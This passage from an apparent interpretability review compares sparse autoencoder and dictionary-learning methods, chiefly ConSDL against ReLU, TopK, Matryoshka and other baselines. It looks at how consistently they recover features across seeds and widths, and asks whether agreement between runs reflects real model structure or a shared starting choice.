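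*Beyond SAEs* reports direct evidence that one-pass encoders fall short. On synthetic data, keeping the decoder of a trained ReLU SAE with 3,072 features and recomputing only the coefficients raised their correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98, and explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89. For a TopK SAE that had learned almost none of its 12,288 true features, the correlation stayed at 0.02. Recomputing coefficients after training cannot fix a bad dictionary, so ConSDL has to use better coefficients from the start of training. When it did, it recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

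The tests on real activations covered GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and two image models, with three widths and three sparsity levels for each. Different seeds changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. The table gives averages over all settings. A usable feature is neither dead nor a near-duplicate of another.

| Method | Decoder cosine | Coefficient correlation | Usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
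| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |

MP-SAE selects features one at a time, at each step adding the one that best explains the remaining error. iSAE is Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK variant, which penalizes overlapping features.

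ConSDL's decoder agreement is 17.6% above the average of the six baselines, and its coefficient agreement is 35.9% above. These figures depend on which baselines are in the average, and the Matryoshka SAE lowers both. When scores are averaged over the four models, the gains over the best baseline for each measure are 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia, decoder agreement is 0.8% below the best baseline and coefficient agreement is 1.1% above it. The most meaningful result is that ConSDL does well on both measures, which no baseline does.

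The comparison also slightly favours ConSDL. For ConSDL and ReLU, the researchers took the sparsity penalties that brought L0 within 15% of the target and chose the one with the highest product of decoder agreement and usable features. They couldn't tune TopK this way because the target L0 fixed k.

Reconstruction and sparse probing scores stayed close to the baselines', so the main drawback is the extra computation. On Pythia with 12,288 features, ConSDL took about 10 times as long to train as TopK and 22 times as long to apply to new text. The experiments did not include models with billions of parameters, where the extra time would matter more.

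High agreement can also come from duplicates. ConSDL's decoder agreement on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85 without the term that separates similar features, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates lowered the agreement to 0.78. Any method that fills a dictionary with copies of a few reliable features could score well.

Dictionaries that agree across seeds can still differ across widths. A "golden retriever" feature in a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 features corresponded to six features in a dictionary of 12,288, for parts such as fur, tails and muzzles. Depending on the model, 45% to 55% of the reproducible features in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU. The finer features may be useful, but someone looking for a canonical list would still have to choose a width.

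### Ordering, paired training, ensembles and generated text

Several other proposals act on different sources of variation:

- **Ordered features.** *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* requires longer and longer prefixes of the feature list to reconstruct the activation vector, so that each position in the list has a role. Matryoshka SAEs do something similar with groups of features, and they were among the least consistent SAEs in two separate comparisons. Nested reconstruction is therefore not enough by itself, though a stricter order might help.
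- **Paired training.** According to Brzozowski and Chung, Marks and colleagues train two SAEs in parallel with a penalty for being dissimilar, which doubles the training cost. Agreement within the pair proves nothing, since the loss rewards it. The real test is whether a second pair, trained separately, finds the same features.
- **Ensembling.** Gadgil and colleagues combine independently initialised SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues contrast this with their own pooling, which removes duplicates and limits the size of the dictionary. Simply joining ten SAEs would give a dictionary ten times as wide that still contained all the unstable features.
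- **Model-generated text.** Cho and colleagues argue that ordinary training text may be partly unlike anything the language model would produce, and report better agreement across seeds after training on the model's own output. But such text could also omit rare concepts, and SAEs learn rare concepts least consistently. A comparison on the same held-out human text would help to rule this out.

### Shared structure or a shared choice?

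It is easy to force dictionaries from different runs to agree. If every run used the same random decoder vectors and never changed them, the dictionaries would match perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from the match. The archetypal experiments are a milder case of this problem, because the cluster centres that the runs share come from the data.

| Method | Did the runs start from different dictionaries? | What the agreement supports |
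|---|---|---|
| Archetypal | not in the original test | mostly a shared choice of starting point |
| Aligned | yes | some convergence, perhaps partly from fewer dead features |
| Pooled | yes, for the source SAEs | shared features, selected after training |
| ConSDL | yes | convergence in both decoders and coefficients |

Convergence from different starting points is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the features are correct, because all runs can share the same bias. In the first toy case, a slightly larger λ gave a single "blue square" feature a lower loss than the pair "blue" and "square". Every seed might then learn the combined feature, even if the model stores the two concepts separately. ConSDL has the best support on this point because it also recovered known features in synthetic data. That data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, but real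 activations may not have this structure.

An imposed choice can still be useful, because researchers who all work with one published dictionary can compare labels and check one another's results, even if some of its features are arbitrary. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, though, since they all used the same dictionary.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these methods makes attribution graphs more reproducible. The closest tests are the SAEBench tasks that remove features to erase a concept. Both pooled and aligned SAEs have been evaluated on these tasks, but the tasks don't compare seeds. ConSDL seems the most promising method, because Li's transfer experiment lost most of the graph when matched features were not active together, and ConSDL's largest gain is in coefficient agreement.

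It would need a new definition of an edge, though, because Li's edges use the downstream feature's encoder vector and ConSDL has no encoder. The derivative of the optimised coefficient could replace the encoder vector, but it depends on which other features are active. In the toy dictionary, the "blue" coefficient responds to changes in h along (1, 0) when "blue" is active alone, and along (1, −0.75) when "blue square" is also active. An edge into "blue" could therefore change when "blue square" becomes active, even if the upstream feature and the model's Jacobian stay the same.
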